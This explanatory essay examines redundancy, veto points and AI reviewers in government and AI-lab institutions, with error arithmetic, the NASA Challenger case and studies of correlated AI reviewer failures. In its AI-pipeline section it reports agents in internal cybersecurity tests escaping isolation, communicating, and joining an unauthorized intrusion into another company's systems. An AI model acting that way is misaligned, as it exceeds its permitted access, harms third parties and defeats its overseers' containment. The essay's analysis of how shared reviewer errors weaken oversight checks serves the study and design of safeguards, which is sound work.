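# Deliberate redundancy and veto points as safety features in AI-run institutions

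## What redundancy and veto points are, and why AI puts them in question

Organizations that handle public money, dangerous machinery or legal power usually do part of their work twice and let more than one person stop it. The repeated work is redundancy, and the places where someone can stop an action are veto points, a term from political science. Both take time and add to wages but help only when something goes wrong, so managers looking for savings tend to target them early. Governments and AI companies are now giving AI systems many of the jobs that included these safeguards, and somebody has to decide which safeguards to rebuild on purpose.

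### One contract, two offices

Suppose a health ministry wants to buy 400 hospital beds. A clerk collects the bids, checks that each supplier exists and meets the specification, and drafts an award to the cheapest acceptable one. A second official, who took no part in the bidding, reads the file and signs it, and the treasury will not pay without that signature. Some months later, an auditor from a separate body rechecks the paperwork for a sample of the year's contracts. The purchase takes perhaps seven weeks, and for most of that time the file is waiting on somebody's desk.

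All three jobs could instead go to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. One agent would read the bids and draft the award, another would approve it, and a third would audit every contract instead of a sample. The hospital would have its order the same morning, and the agents wouldn't skip pages late on a Friday.

Although the organization chart has not changed, one company may have trained the model behind all three agents, so a forged certificate that fools the drafting agent may well fool the approving agent too. The clerk could have refused to go along with an award to the minister's cousin, and the auditor worked for a different employer. In the new office, whoever controls the instructions can change all three agents' jobs at once.

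Pieces of this second office already exist. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), a survey by an organization of mostly rich countries, covers a Korean system that drafts requests for proposals and checks them against procurement rules, and a Brazilian system, Alice, that screens public purchases for fraud and error. In 2023 Alice screened nearly 191,000 acquisitions and triggered 203 audits, on contracts worth the equivalent of 4.15 billion euros. The time needed to process an audit fell from 400 days to 8, which makes the slower process hard to defend.

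### Redundancy, veto points and friction

Redundancy means having more people, systems or steps than a task needs when nothing goes wrong. One form is duplication, as when two clerks add up the same bids separately. Another is overlap, where people with different jobs can catch some of the same problems. For example, a lawyer checking a contract's wording and a treasury official checking the bank details would both probably notice that the supplier does not exist. The political scientist Martin Landau defended both forms in 1969, against a profession that mostly regarded them as bad management.

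A veto point is a step at which someone or something can stop a proposed action, such as the second signature on the bed contract. Friction is a wider term for anything that makes an institution's action slower or harder, whether or not anyone designed it. A compulsory thirty-day wait is friction, and so is a form that exists in only one language. Redundancy and veto points nearly always add friction, but plenty of friction adds no safety, and people who argue about friction often have different examples in mind.

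Checks can fail in two ways. A false pass is a harmful action that the checks let through, as when all three officials accept a forged fire-safety certificate. If the second signatory rejects the best bid because it lacks a stamp, the checks have stopped a good action, which is called a false block. False passes can lead to scandals and inquiries, but false blocks are harder to see. A patient who waited for a bed, for example, seldom learns which missing signature caused the delay.

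Checks also differ in whether they repeat the work or can stop it, and many do only one of these. The auditor repeats the clerk's work thoroughly, but only after the ministry has paid, so an audit can at most recover the money or deter the next clerk. The second signatory can stop the purchase, but doesn't repeat the clerk's work if they read only the clerk's summary.

The US government's rules for its use of AI give the power to review a system and the power to block it to different people. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, requires agencies to write an impact assessment before they deploy AI for consequential decisions. A reviewer from inside the agency who took no part in the development must look for gaps in the assessment. The reviewer's comments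 then go to the official who accepts the risk and signs. The reviewer cannot block the system, and the official who can block it depends largely on what the reviewer found. Similarly, the OECD says that the effect of committees that review government AI depends on whether they can make or enforce decisions or only advise.

Automation can leave an official's veto apparently intact while removing the independent reading the official needs to judge when to use it. This happens when the official can still stop a decision but sees only an AI-written summary of the case.

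### How much of the decision the AI makes

An office like the health ministry's can use AI to different degrees. It can use AI as an adviser that finds, sorts or summarizes material, while a person makes the decision from the material itself. It can
 give AI a larger role, where the AI in effect decides and a person signs. Or it can let AI run the process, while people set its goals and limits and look at the results afterwards. An AI-run institution is an organization in which AI systems make or carry out most decisions, whether or not people formally sign them off.

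The words "whether or not" matter because a signature is weak evidence of who decided. The US government's personnel office, OPM, addresses this in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026). Under OMB's rules, an AI use counts as "high-impact" when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. OPM tells agencies to apply this test by asking what actually supplied the justification for the decision, which can be an AI output "even where a human formally approves the result."

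When an AI helps screen job applications, OPM generally treats it as an aid if it extracts an applicant's qualifications and points to the documents, and the official then reads the whole package and would reach the same result from the documents alone. If officials in practice ratify the AI's output without reading the record, or if their written reasons for turning someone down merely restate the AI's, OPM treats the AI as the basis of the decision and the extra safeguards apply. The test is sensible but hard to enforce, because an office that reads the record and one that doesn't can produce almost identical paperwork, and the agency itself decides which description fits.

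Agencies' judgments about which AI uses are high-impact have already caused some argument. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counts 110 federal uses in a category presumed to be high-impact that agencies decided were not. Many of those agencies reasoned that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision, a definition that Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution called "extremely narrow." Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, would prefer to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all, which is much easier to establish. But that test would also cover a great many spell-checkers and search tools, so it is not obviously better.

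Officials and vendors mostly use the word "agentic" for the furthest degree of automation. *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) describes systems of several coordinated agents that break down tasks and pursue complex objectives over long periods with minimal human supervision. A person sets the goal and the boundaries, but the process doesn't require a second signature unless somebody adds that step.

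### How far governments have gone

The American press often cites a figure of 3,611 AI uses across the executive branch. *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, gives that total as of April 13, 2026, with 1,818 of the uses deployed or in pilot. The figure comes from an inventory that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) compiles from agencies' own reports and publishes on the code-sharing site GitHub.

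The total is reliable, but the growth figures are less so. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a 105% rise from 1,757 use cases in 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives a 69% rise, which implies about 2,130 use cases in 2024. Some of the rise also comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had changed what it reported, with no major change in what it did.

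A "use" may be a call-centre voice bot or a tool that helps decide a claim, and about 9% of the entries are systems that agencies have already retired. The list omits the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department, which keeps a separate classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies can also certify common uses of ordinary commercial products in bulk, though they must still list any high-impact use individually.

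That makes the high-impact count more informative. It is 445, about 12% of the inventory. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of these, the Justice Department for 114 and Homeland Security for 55. *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that Veterans Affairs' full list of 367 ranges from clinical tools to systems that help process benefits. Brookings found that 17 uses at the Social Security Administration, just over half of its list, support service delivery and benefits processing.

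Brookings also found that entries for more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the information OMB requires about safeguards, such as testing, monitoring or appeals. When a field is blank, nobody outside the agency can tell whether the safeguard exists. Agencies had until April 2026 to bring these uses into line with the rules or stop them. Around that time, several revised their entries; some added detail, and some removed the high-impact label.

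Elsewhere, AI adoption is higher and controls are less common. Of the 36 OECD member countries that responded to the organisation's survey, 35 used AI somewhere in government. Thirty-one used it for internal processes, 27 in public services and 13 in policymaking. Only 14 required a risk assessment before deployment, 12 had internal committees to review AI use, and 11 audited systems afterwards. The United States and Germany did not respond. The answers cover 2023 and 2024, so they provide little evidence about AI agents.

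In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates government said it would move half of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making," according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. The government will assess ministers partly on how fast they make the change, which gives them little reason to keep slow steps that might be useful. The Cabinet has since approved a first list of services to convert and a programme to train 80,000 federal employees, the Dubai Media Office reported.

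Practice is more modest so far. The government launched its first four agents in May, for procurement, tax audit, customer service and technical support. According to Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects, key features* (2026), the procurement agent "supports procurement teams" and the customer-service agent gives staff quicker access to information. Both descriptions are of assisting staff, which is some way short of running the process. Most government AI elsewhere is probably at a similar point, although inventories of AI uses don't measure how many officials have stopped reading the files themselves.

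### The AI development pipeline

Companies that build AI models face the same choices about their own work. A model passes through roughly these stages, though developers often loop back:

- **Data:** the company collects and filters the material from which the model will learn.
- **Training:** large computing runs adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well, and further rounds shape its behaviour.
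- **Testing:** staff, outside evaluators and other AI systems probe what the model can do and how it might misbehave.
- **Internal use:** the company's own employees and software put the model to work before anyone outside has it.
- **Release:** customers or the public gain access.

A release gate is a review that a model must pass before its next stage of training, internal use or release. Harm can start before public release, which is the obvious point for such a gate. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes an incident during testing in July 2026. About 1,200 AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests were supposed to work in isolation but found a way to communicate, and some 700 of them took part in an unauthorized intrusion into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

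### Safeguard or waste

Defenders of friction argue that it limits power. "Friction is a pillar of democracy," writes Gao in *Friction Is a Feature, an Interview with Bruce Schneier*, a companion piece to a conversation with the security expert. Gao argues that selective friction tempers government's more radical impulses and forces people to deliberate, while AI magnifies existing power by removing practical limits on its use. One version of this argument holds that liberal government has always relied on the need for many people's cooperation. The worry is that automation can remove a safeguard without anyone deciding to abolish it. The second signatory existed partly because one clerk could not do everything, and once one system can, an efficiency review may eliminate the post without any discussion of safety.

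Adding more agents may not restore the safeguard. Törnberg points out that nominally separate agents may share a model, training data and systematic errors, so their agreement "may provide little independent evidence." He would separate producing work from evaluating it, and draw reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families.

The case against redundancy and veto points begins with delay, which harms people waiting for benefits, and an audit that takes 400 days protects few taxpayers. OMB orders agencies to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks" and avoid duplicative spending, and it asks them to match safeguards to the expected risk so as to "reduce redundancy and unnecessary burden." It also gives an example in which requiring human approval would be dangerous, an automatic safety mechanism that has to act immediately to prevent harm. Staff shortages are another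 objection. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, by the reporter K. Sophie Will (2026), quotes Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the US Agriculture Department, who said of human oversight of every AI task that "we just don't have the resources anymore." Rojas would let the tools do the work and report back. At the same conference, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, disagreed, comparing AI to a gun in the hands of a child, for which the adult remains responsible.

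The two camps are closer than they sound. Gao grants that some friction, above all language barriers, only shuts people out, and welcomes AI translation for that reason. Rojas wants agents to have minimal privileges and to run on networks that people monitor continuously. The OMB memorandum that tells agencies to clear bottlenecks also requires the independent reviewer, human oversight, and a timely human review for people harmed by an AI-enabled decision. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements only with a written finding that meeting them would raise the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations.

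They disagree mostly about facts: how many bad actions a given signature or delay catches, how many good ones it holds up, and whether a cheap AI check catches the same things as the person it replaces. AI makes an extra check cost almost nothing, which could justify more redundancy as easily as less. Few governments are collecting the evidence that would settle the disagreement. Only 10 of the 36 countries in the OECD's survey reported measuring the impact of their AI uses in any way, though half said evidence of potential efficiency or savings had informed their decisions to adopt them.

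## How adding checks trades one kind of error for another

Each required signature catches some share of the bad actions that reach it and delays some share of the good ones. With rough estimates of both shares, an institution can work out whether another signature is worth adding. The theory began with a simpler case, in which a part either works or fails.

### Reliable organizations from unreliable parts

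Landau began the 1969 defence of redundancy with an airliner that had landed safely despite a rudder fault. The pilot had compensated by using other features of the aircraft. Landau wrote that a commercial airliner is reliable because it is "a very redundant system."

When parts fail independently, the chance that they all fail is the product of their individual chances of failing. Suppose an aircraft needs only one working part of a certain kind, and each such part fails one time in ten. Two will both fail one time in a hundred, and three will all fail one time in a thousand. Landau thought public agencies could work the same way, so that an organization with more people or offices than it strictly needed could be more reliable than any one of them.

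Landau also argued that redundancy helps people notice mistakes. He warned, in a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), that an organization with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect error. If two clerks add up the same bids and get different totals, the ministry knows that at least one is wrong, whereas a single clerk's mistake could go unnoticed. For the same reason, Landau wanted agencies that were unsure which policy would work to try several separately at the same time, so they could compare them. Acquisition Talk applies this to the F-35 fighter, for which the Pentagon committed early to a single programme. The political scientist Jonathan Bendor took up Landau's argument in *Parallel Systems*, a 1985 book about redundancy in government.

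Some duplication has nothing to do with reliability. In the 1950s the US Air Force developed a missile called Thor while the Army developed a very similar one called Jupiter. Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, attribute this to each service's wish to expand. They also distinguish spare units from units that add capacity. A second radio link is a spare because the commander needs only one copy of the message to arrive, whereas a second armoured division adds capacity because the commander uses both. A third AI agent in a procurement office is a spare if it rereads files the other two have read, but adds capacity if it takes a third of the files.

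Landau and Chisholm (1988), in *The arrogance of optimism*, call efficiency "the most pernicious doctrine ever laid on the public administration." They concede that spending on reliability has a theoretical optimum, but they cite the engineer Patrick O'Connor, who knew of no programme that had spent too much. That may well be true of spare parts, which mostly add expense and weight, but reviewers can also stop things that ought to go ahead.

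### Three reviewers under different rules

Let *m* be the chance that one reviewer approves a bad action, and *f* the chance that one reviewer stops a good action. Assume for now that reviewers make mistakes independently of one another.

Suppose each of *n* reviewers independently approves a bad action with probability *m* and rejects a good one with probability *f*. If all of them must approve, a bad action passes only if every reviewer errs, which has probability *m*ⁿ, while a good action is blocked if at least one errs, which has probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If one approval is enough, the pattern reverses, so a bad action passes with probability 1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ and a good one is blocked with probability *f*ⁿ.

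A rule that two of three must approve falls in between. A bad action passes if exactly two reviewers are wrong or all three are, which gives 3*m*²(1 − *m*) + *m*³. The false-block rate has the same form with *f* in place of *m*. For reviewers who pass 10% of bad actions and block 5% of good ones, the results are:

| Rule | False passes | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 10% | 5% |
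| All three must approve | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Two of three must approve | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Any one of three may approve | 27.1% | 0.01% |

Compared with a single reviewer, three reviewers with a veto each cut false passes a hundredfold but nearly triple false blocks. The two-of-three rule reduces both kinds of error relative to a single reviewer, though it lets through 28 times as many bad actions as three vetoes do.

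*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) compares three ways an organization can decide on proposals. In a hierarchy, a proposal passes from one level to the next, and any level can reject it. In a polyarchy, a second unit reviews a proposal only if the first has rejected it, much as an inventor refused by one bank tries another. In a committee, all members review every proposal and then vote.

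A hierarchy makes the same errors as a committee that requires unanimity, but it needs fewer readings because a proposal rejected at one level goes no further. With the figures above, a good proposal gets an average of 2.85 readings in a three-level hierarchy, 3 in a committee and 1.05 in a polyarchy. Sah and Stiglitz show that better proposals strengthen the case for polyarchies over committees, and for committees over hierarchies. The case for hierarchies is stronger when bad proposals are common or very harmful.

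Economists and political scientists call the two mistakes type I and type II errors, but disagree on which is which. Sah and Stiglitz use type I for rejecting a good project, while Bendor and Kumar's *The Perfect is the Enemy of the Best* (2005) uses it for approving a bad drug.

### When one more veto pays

How many vetoes to have depends on the error rates, the share of proposals that are bad (*q*), the loss from a false pass (*L*), and the loss from a false block (*C*).

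Suppose a procurement system already has *n* vetoes and is considering another. The new reviewer helps only with bad contracts that everyone else has missed, a share *q* × *m*ⁿ of all proposals, and catches a fraction 1 − *m* of those. The new reviewer also blocks a fraction *f* of the good contracts that everyone else has approved, a share (1 − *q*) × (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The extra veto therefore pays, before counting the reviewer's time, when

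*q* *L* *m*ⁿ (1 − *m*) > (1 − *q*) *C* *f* (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Suppose that one in a thousand of a million contracts is bad. Suppose also that blocking a good contract costs 1,000 euros in delay and rework, while letting a bad one pass costs 10 million euros.

| Veto added | Extra bad contracts stopped | Loss avoided | Cost of extra false blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 900 | 9,000,000 | 49,950 |
| Second | 90 | 900,000 | 47,450 |
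| Third | 9 | 90,000 | 45,080 |
| Fourth | 0.9 | 9,000 | 42,830 |

Each new veto has a tenth of the benefit of the one before, but the loss it causes falls by only 5%, so a third veto is worth adding and a fourth isn't. With these numbers and free review, Sah and Stiglitz's formula for the best number of levels in a hierarchy gives about 2.7, which rounds to three.

Running a dangerous process with only one safeguard can be worse than not running it at all. With a single reviewer, the ministry would do slightly better to reject every contract unread. The hundred bad contracts that the reviewer misses cost 1,000,000 units and the false blocks cost another 49,950, while rejecting everything costs 999,000.

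Three vetoes are worth having, but they look bad to the officials whose contracts are rejected. They stop 999 bad contracts and about 142,500 good ones, so an official who thinks the reviewers rejected a good contract by mistake will be right more than 99 times in 100. Complaints about pointless vetoes are therefore weak evidence that an institution has too many.

Before counting reviewers' time, the third veto's net benefit is about 45 euros per contract. That reviewer reads about 90% of the files, so the veto is worth having only if each reading costs less than about 50 euros. An hour of a qualified official's time could easily cost more. The second veto is worth having even if each reading costs nearly 900 euros.

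### Two kinds of error at NASA

In *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, Heimann (1993) extended Landau's theory to both kinds of error and applied it to NASA before and after the 1986 loss of the shuttle. NASA makes a false pass when it launches an unsafe vehicle and a false block when it keeps a safe one on the ground.

According to Landau and Chisholm, NASA developed alternative designs in parallel during the Apollo programme, and a unit outside the normal chain of command independently reviewed every critical decision, including whether to launch. For the shuttle, NASA's main concern was staying within budget. It cut testing and parallel development and adopted what its officials called "success-oriented management." The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, asked NASA to postpone it. A senior NASA official replied, "My God,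 Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" The engineers' objection never reached the person who made the final decision.

The official was complaining about a false block. The engineers could object but had no veto, and the people above them worried much more about delay than about a risk that had not yet killed a shuttle crew. Landau and Chisholm blame the pursuit of efficiency, which fits the record, though redundancy under the older system didn't prevent the 1967 ground fire that killed three Apollo astronauts.

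Heimann, in *The control of the use of beneficial but potentially dangerous technologies*, compares NASA with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. Politicians tell both agencies not to hold back useful technology and not to allow a major accident. The book pays particular attention to the FDA's handling of new AIDS drugs, where either a false block or a false pass could kill patients.

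An agency that adjusts its checks by experience may not find the right balance, because one kind of error can be too rare to observe. Bendor and Kumar establish a condition that an agency's method of adjustment must satisfy for the agency to become optimally reliable. In the procurement example, suppose the ministry handles 1,000 contracts a year and drops its third veto. The number of good contracts blocked falls from about 142 a year to 97, which officials welcome. The expected rate of disasters also rises from one in a thousand years to one in a hundred, but officials are unlikely to notice this during their careers.

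An automated office that handles a million contracts a year would learn much faster, because dropping the third veto would raise its false passes from one a year to ten. But each bad contract would cost 10 million euros. The ministry could get some of the same information for less money by slipping forged files into the queue and counting how many its reviewers approve.

### Reviewers with interests of their own

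The arithmetic so far assumes that everybody wants the same outcome and some people misjudge how to get it. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock assume instead that people want different things. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, they ask how many members' agreement a rational person would want a group to require for a collective decision.

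They weigh two costs. The first is external costs, the harms that other people's decisions impose on the individual. If anyone in a town could order road repairs at the taxpayers' expense, each resident would get their own street mended and the town would spend far too much on roads. External costs fall as more people have to agree, and they reach zero when everyone must agree, since nobody would consent to a decision that left them worse off.

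Decision-making costs are the time and effort needed to reach agreement, and they rise as more people must agree. They rise steeply near unanimity, because the others can't replace a vote that someone withholds. When a proposal needs 60 of 100 votes, its backers can ignore someone who demands too much and ask somebody else, but when it needs all 100, every voter can hold out for most of the gains. The best rule has the lowest sum of the two costs. A later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, treats decision costs as the only rational economic reason to accept anything less than unanimity.

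Buchanan and Tullock see nothing special about a simple majority and expect people to want different rules for different decisions. They would require wider agreement for decisions that could severely harm someone, such as a change in what a landowner may build, which in some towns needs near-consensus among the neighbours. Their argument assumes that people choose the rules before they know which side they'll be on. It works badly where one group expects to stay dominant, as a department that already controls the AI system might.

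A neighbour with a veto over building plans uses it to protect their own house, whereas the second signatory on the hospital contract protects the ministry from the clerk's mistakes. The neighbour may also block a good plan to extract a payment, so vetoes can do much more harm than honest errors alone would cause. An AI reviewer with no stake in the outcome has no reason to bargain like this, though the agency or company that writes its instructions might.

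People may also work differently once they share a task. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, criticizes earlier models for taking agencies' behaviour as given, and instead models agencies that choose how much effort to make and which policies to pursue. One danger is that each agency leaves the work to the others. If adding a third signature makes all three officials less careful, so that each passes 22% of bad contracts instead of 10%, the three together let through slightly more bad contracts than the original two did.

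### When review costs almost nothing

Sah and Stiglitz prove that cheaper review justifies more levels in a hierarchy, so cheap AI review should mean more vetoes. But the ministry in the example should add only one, going from two vetoes when a human reading costs 200 euros to three when AI review is free. A fourth still isn't worth adding, because most of its cost comes from the good contracts it blocks, and a free reviewer blocks those as often as an expensive one. A hundred free reviewers with a veto each would stop more than 99% of good contracts.

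Cheap review is much more useful if the institution counts votes. Sah and Stiglitz point out that a committee's decisions approach perfection as it grows, provided the share of votes it requires lies between the rate at which members approve bad proposals and the rate at which they approve good ones. Here that range is 10% to 95%, which excludes unanimity. If four of five reviewers must approve, about 0.05% of bad contracts pass and 2.3% of good ones fail. Both error rates are lower than with three reviewers who each have a veto.

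The Moore–Shannon theorem shows that engineers can build a perfectly reliable system from unreliable parts if they use enough of them. Sah (1991) thought it had little use for organizations because it requires infinitely many parts, which to an economist means infinite cost. AI lowers the cost of each reviewer, so the limit becomes how independent the reviewers' mistakes are, and five copies of one model may be closer to one reviewer than to five.

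Voting also takes power away from the person who is right when everyone else is wrong. If a launch needs four approvals out of five, the other four voters can overrule an engineer who has noticed a bad seal, whereas a veto would let that engineer stop the launch. Sah and Stiglitz suggest that people in apparently important jobs so often feel powerless partly because more important decisions need more people's approval, which leaves each person with less influence.

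### When the loss is very large or unknown

A larger possible loss justifies more vetoes, but the number grows slowly. In the procurement example, a third veto is worth adding once a bad contract costs about 5,000 times as much as a false block, and a fourth once it costs about 47,600 times as much. Each further veto requires a loss 9.5 times larger. If a bad contract costs a billion times as much as a false block, the best number is eight, which would stop about a third of all good proposals.

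In theory, a committee of fifteen independent reviewers, eleven of whom must approve, would do far better than the eight vetoes. It would let through no more bad actions, about one in a hundred million, and would block fewer than one good action in a thousand. But no realistic test could show that the reviewers were independent enough to achieve the one-in-a-hundred-million rate, so I would put very little weight on that figure in a real institution.

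A rough estimate of the loss is often enough. Any figure between about 5,000 and 47,600 leads to three vetoes, so the ministry needs to know the loss only to within a factor of about ten. The same is true of the share of bad proposals, since a tenfold error in either has almost the same effect. If an AI system drafts contracts so well that only one in 10,000 is bad, the ministry can drop from three vetoes to two, unless the system's wider reach has also increased the loss from each bad contract.

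NASA's estimates were further off than that. A manager testified that the chance of a catastrophic booster failure was 1 in 100,000. Landau and Chisholm, drawing on an interview with the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, put it closer to 1 in 1,000. In the procurement example, a hundredfold error of this kind would change the number of vetoes needed by about two. Landau and Chisholm also cite a conservative estimate of $3.2 billion for the cost of the disaster. At the manager's odds, the expected loss per launch was $32,000, which would hardly pay for a safety review, but at the higher odds it was $3.2 million.

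Sometimes an estimate is missing because people didn't want to see it. Jones writes in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that the predicted chance of another fatal Apollo accident was so appalling that managers stopped the analysis to avoid alarming the public. The shuttle's designers then accepted a risk that was both high and unknown. Leaving the loss from an accident out of the calculation has the same effect as setting it to zero, which makes even a single veto point look wasteful.

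If nobody can put an upper limit on the loss, the formula gives no maximum number of vetoes. Institutions can instead refuse to take that kind of action at all. Buchanan and Tullock similarly argue that someone who fears confiscation of property may prefer to keep a matter out of the government's hands unless decisions require near-unanimity. For a ministry with three vetoes and no fourth reviewer whose mistakes are independent, refusing every proposal leads to a smaller expected loss once a false pass does more than about 857,000 times as much harm as a false block. To use that threshold, the ministry needs to know only whether the loss is likely to exceed it, not the exact amount.

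## When AI reviewers make the same mistakes

The third veto in the procurement example was worth adding because its reviewer missed different contracts from the other two. Three AI reviewers that run on similar models may all miss the same contracts, in which case the third adds delay without catching much more. This is a common-cause failure, in which several checks fail for one shared reason. Since 2025, several research groups have measured how often AI systems fail this way.

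### Why extra reviewers stop helping

Safety engineers often use the beta-factor model for equipment with this weakness. It splits each reviewer's misses into a share β, whose cause affects every reviewer at once, and a remainder that strikes each reviewer separately. If each reviewer misses a fraction *m* of bad actions, the chance that all *n* miss the same one is about

β*m* + ((1 − β)*m*)ⁿ

The first term, the chance of a shared failure, doesn't contain *n*, so adding reviewers shrinks only the second term. The figures in the table are for reviewers who each pass 10% of bad contracts, with a tenth of those misses assumed to have a shared cause.

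| Reviewers who must all approve | Bad contracts passed if misses are independent | Bad contracts passed if β = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| 10 | practically none | 1.00% |

Suppose each AI reviewer misses 10% of bad contracts, and a tenth of those misses are mistakes that every reviewer makes. Three reviewers would then let through about 1.1% of bad contracts, roughly ten times the 0.1% expected if their mistakes were independent. Adding more reviewers could not bring the rate below 1%, because all of them would miss the same 1% of bad contracts.

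For the ministry with a million contracts a year, a thousand of them bad, that floor means ten bad contracts get through every year, at a loss of 100 million euros. A fourth reviewer of the same kind would stop less than one more bad contract a year while blocking about 43,000 good ones, at a cost of 43 million euros. A fourth reviewer who is just as fallible but immune to the shared cause would stop nearly ten, saving about 97 million euros. So a fourth veto, which wasn't worth its cost when all misses were independent, is worth it when some are shared, provided the added reviewer is immune to the shared cause.

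The model is crude because its shared causes of error affect either every reviewer or none, while a real one might affect three out of five. Using it also requires a value for β, which few institutions have tried to estimate.

### How many votes a panel is worth

A panel that votes needs a different measure, its effective number of votes. This is the number of independent reviewers whose average error would have the same variance as the panel's. Let ρ be the average correlation between two reviewers' errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of the average error of *n* reviewers is (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n* times that of one reviewer's error, compared with 1/*n* times if the reviewers are independent. The panel therefore has *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) effective votes. As the panel grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.4, even a thousand reviewers are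 worth only about two and a half independent ones.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the same formula, which comes from survey sampling, to nine AI models from seven developers. Here ρ is the average correlation between two models' records of right and wrong answers. In the main test, ρ was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. At that correlation, a panel of any size would have at most about 2.6 effective votes.

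Three of the tests used sentences that 100 people had already labelled. In two of them, the models decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. In the third, they chose the likelier of two explanations. In a fourth test, RewardBench, they picked the better of two AI answers. Kohli also simulated how well nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have done.

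| Test | Best single model | Majority of nine | Expected from independent judges | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| Choice of explanation (AlphaNLI) | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| Choice of better answer (RewardBench) | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

Weighting votes by each model's accuracy, or using a standard statistical method to infer which models to trust, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual results and those expected if the models' errors were independent. Removing Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from the panel raised accuracy on the main test by 1.3 percentage points because its errors largely repeated those of other members.

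Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it looks. On the main test, all nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. No voting rule could have caught these 29 errors, because every model gave the same wrong answer.

Ambiguous sentences don't fully explain the panel's low figure. A model counts as wrong here whenever it disagrees with most of 100 people, but the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the items where at least 80% of those people agreed. The figure was lowest on RewardBench, which has fixed right answers. Kohli estimates that ten people labelling the same sentences were worth more, between 4.0 and 5.8 votes depending on the test.

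The number of effective votes can still make an institution that relies on vetoes look safer than it is. In the beta-factor example, the correlation between two reviewers is only 0.09, so the three reviewers count as about 2.5 votes. Yet the chance that all three miss a bad contract is ten times what it would be if they were independent. The number is misleading here because it describes how a panel does on average, and a disaster happens only when every reviewer is wrong at once.

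### Separately written programs

Software engineers ran into this problem long before AI reviewers existed. In the 1970s they proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority result. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which separately written versions failed on the same inputs more often than they would have by chance. The programmers had read ambiguous requirements the same way and chosen similar designs. Since several teams also cost several times as much as one, the method survived mainly in specialized fields such as railway signalling.

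AI removes most of that cost. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues repeated the exercise with twelve AI models and 224 programming contest problems. For each problem, every model wrote programs in five languages and under three styles of instruction, one of which asked for an unconventional solution. The researchers discarded programs that failed three basic tests and ran the rest on about 30 more.

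Two programs that each fail 6 of 30 tests should share about 1.2 failures by chance. About 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance on ordinary inputs, and about 72% did on awkward inputs, such as the largest a problem allows. A single program solved its problem completely 88% of the time, a majority of three 90%, and a majority of five 91%. Panels of five achieved only 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have brought, and only 24% when all five programs came from the same model.

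Asking for an unconventional solution made almost no difference. Nogueira and colleagues also read roughly 650 faulty programs by hand and found that programs could fail in different ways because of the same fault. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, mostly because they relied on the overall size of a grid and ignored how its contents were arranged. An institution that measures how differently its reviewers behave could easily conclude that they are independent when they share a fault.

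Some of the overlap arises because certain tests are harder for everyone, while the researchers' baseline treats all tests of one type as equally hard. The cause of the overlap doesn't change how many bad contracts get past a ministry's reviewers, but it does change the remedy. The ministry needs better reviewers if the missed cases are hard, and a more varied set of reviewers if they share the same habits. Contest problems are also unusually precise, so AI may do worse with a vague government specification than in these results.

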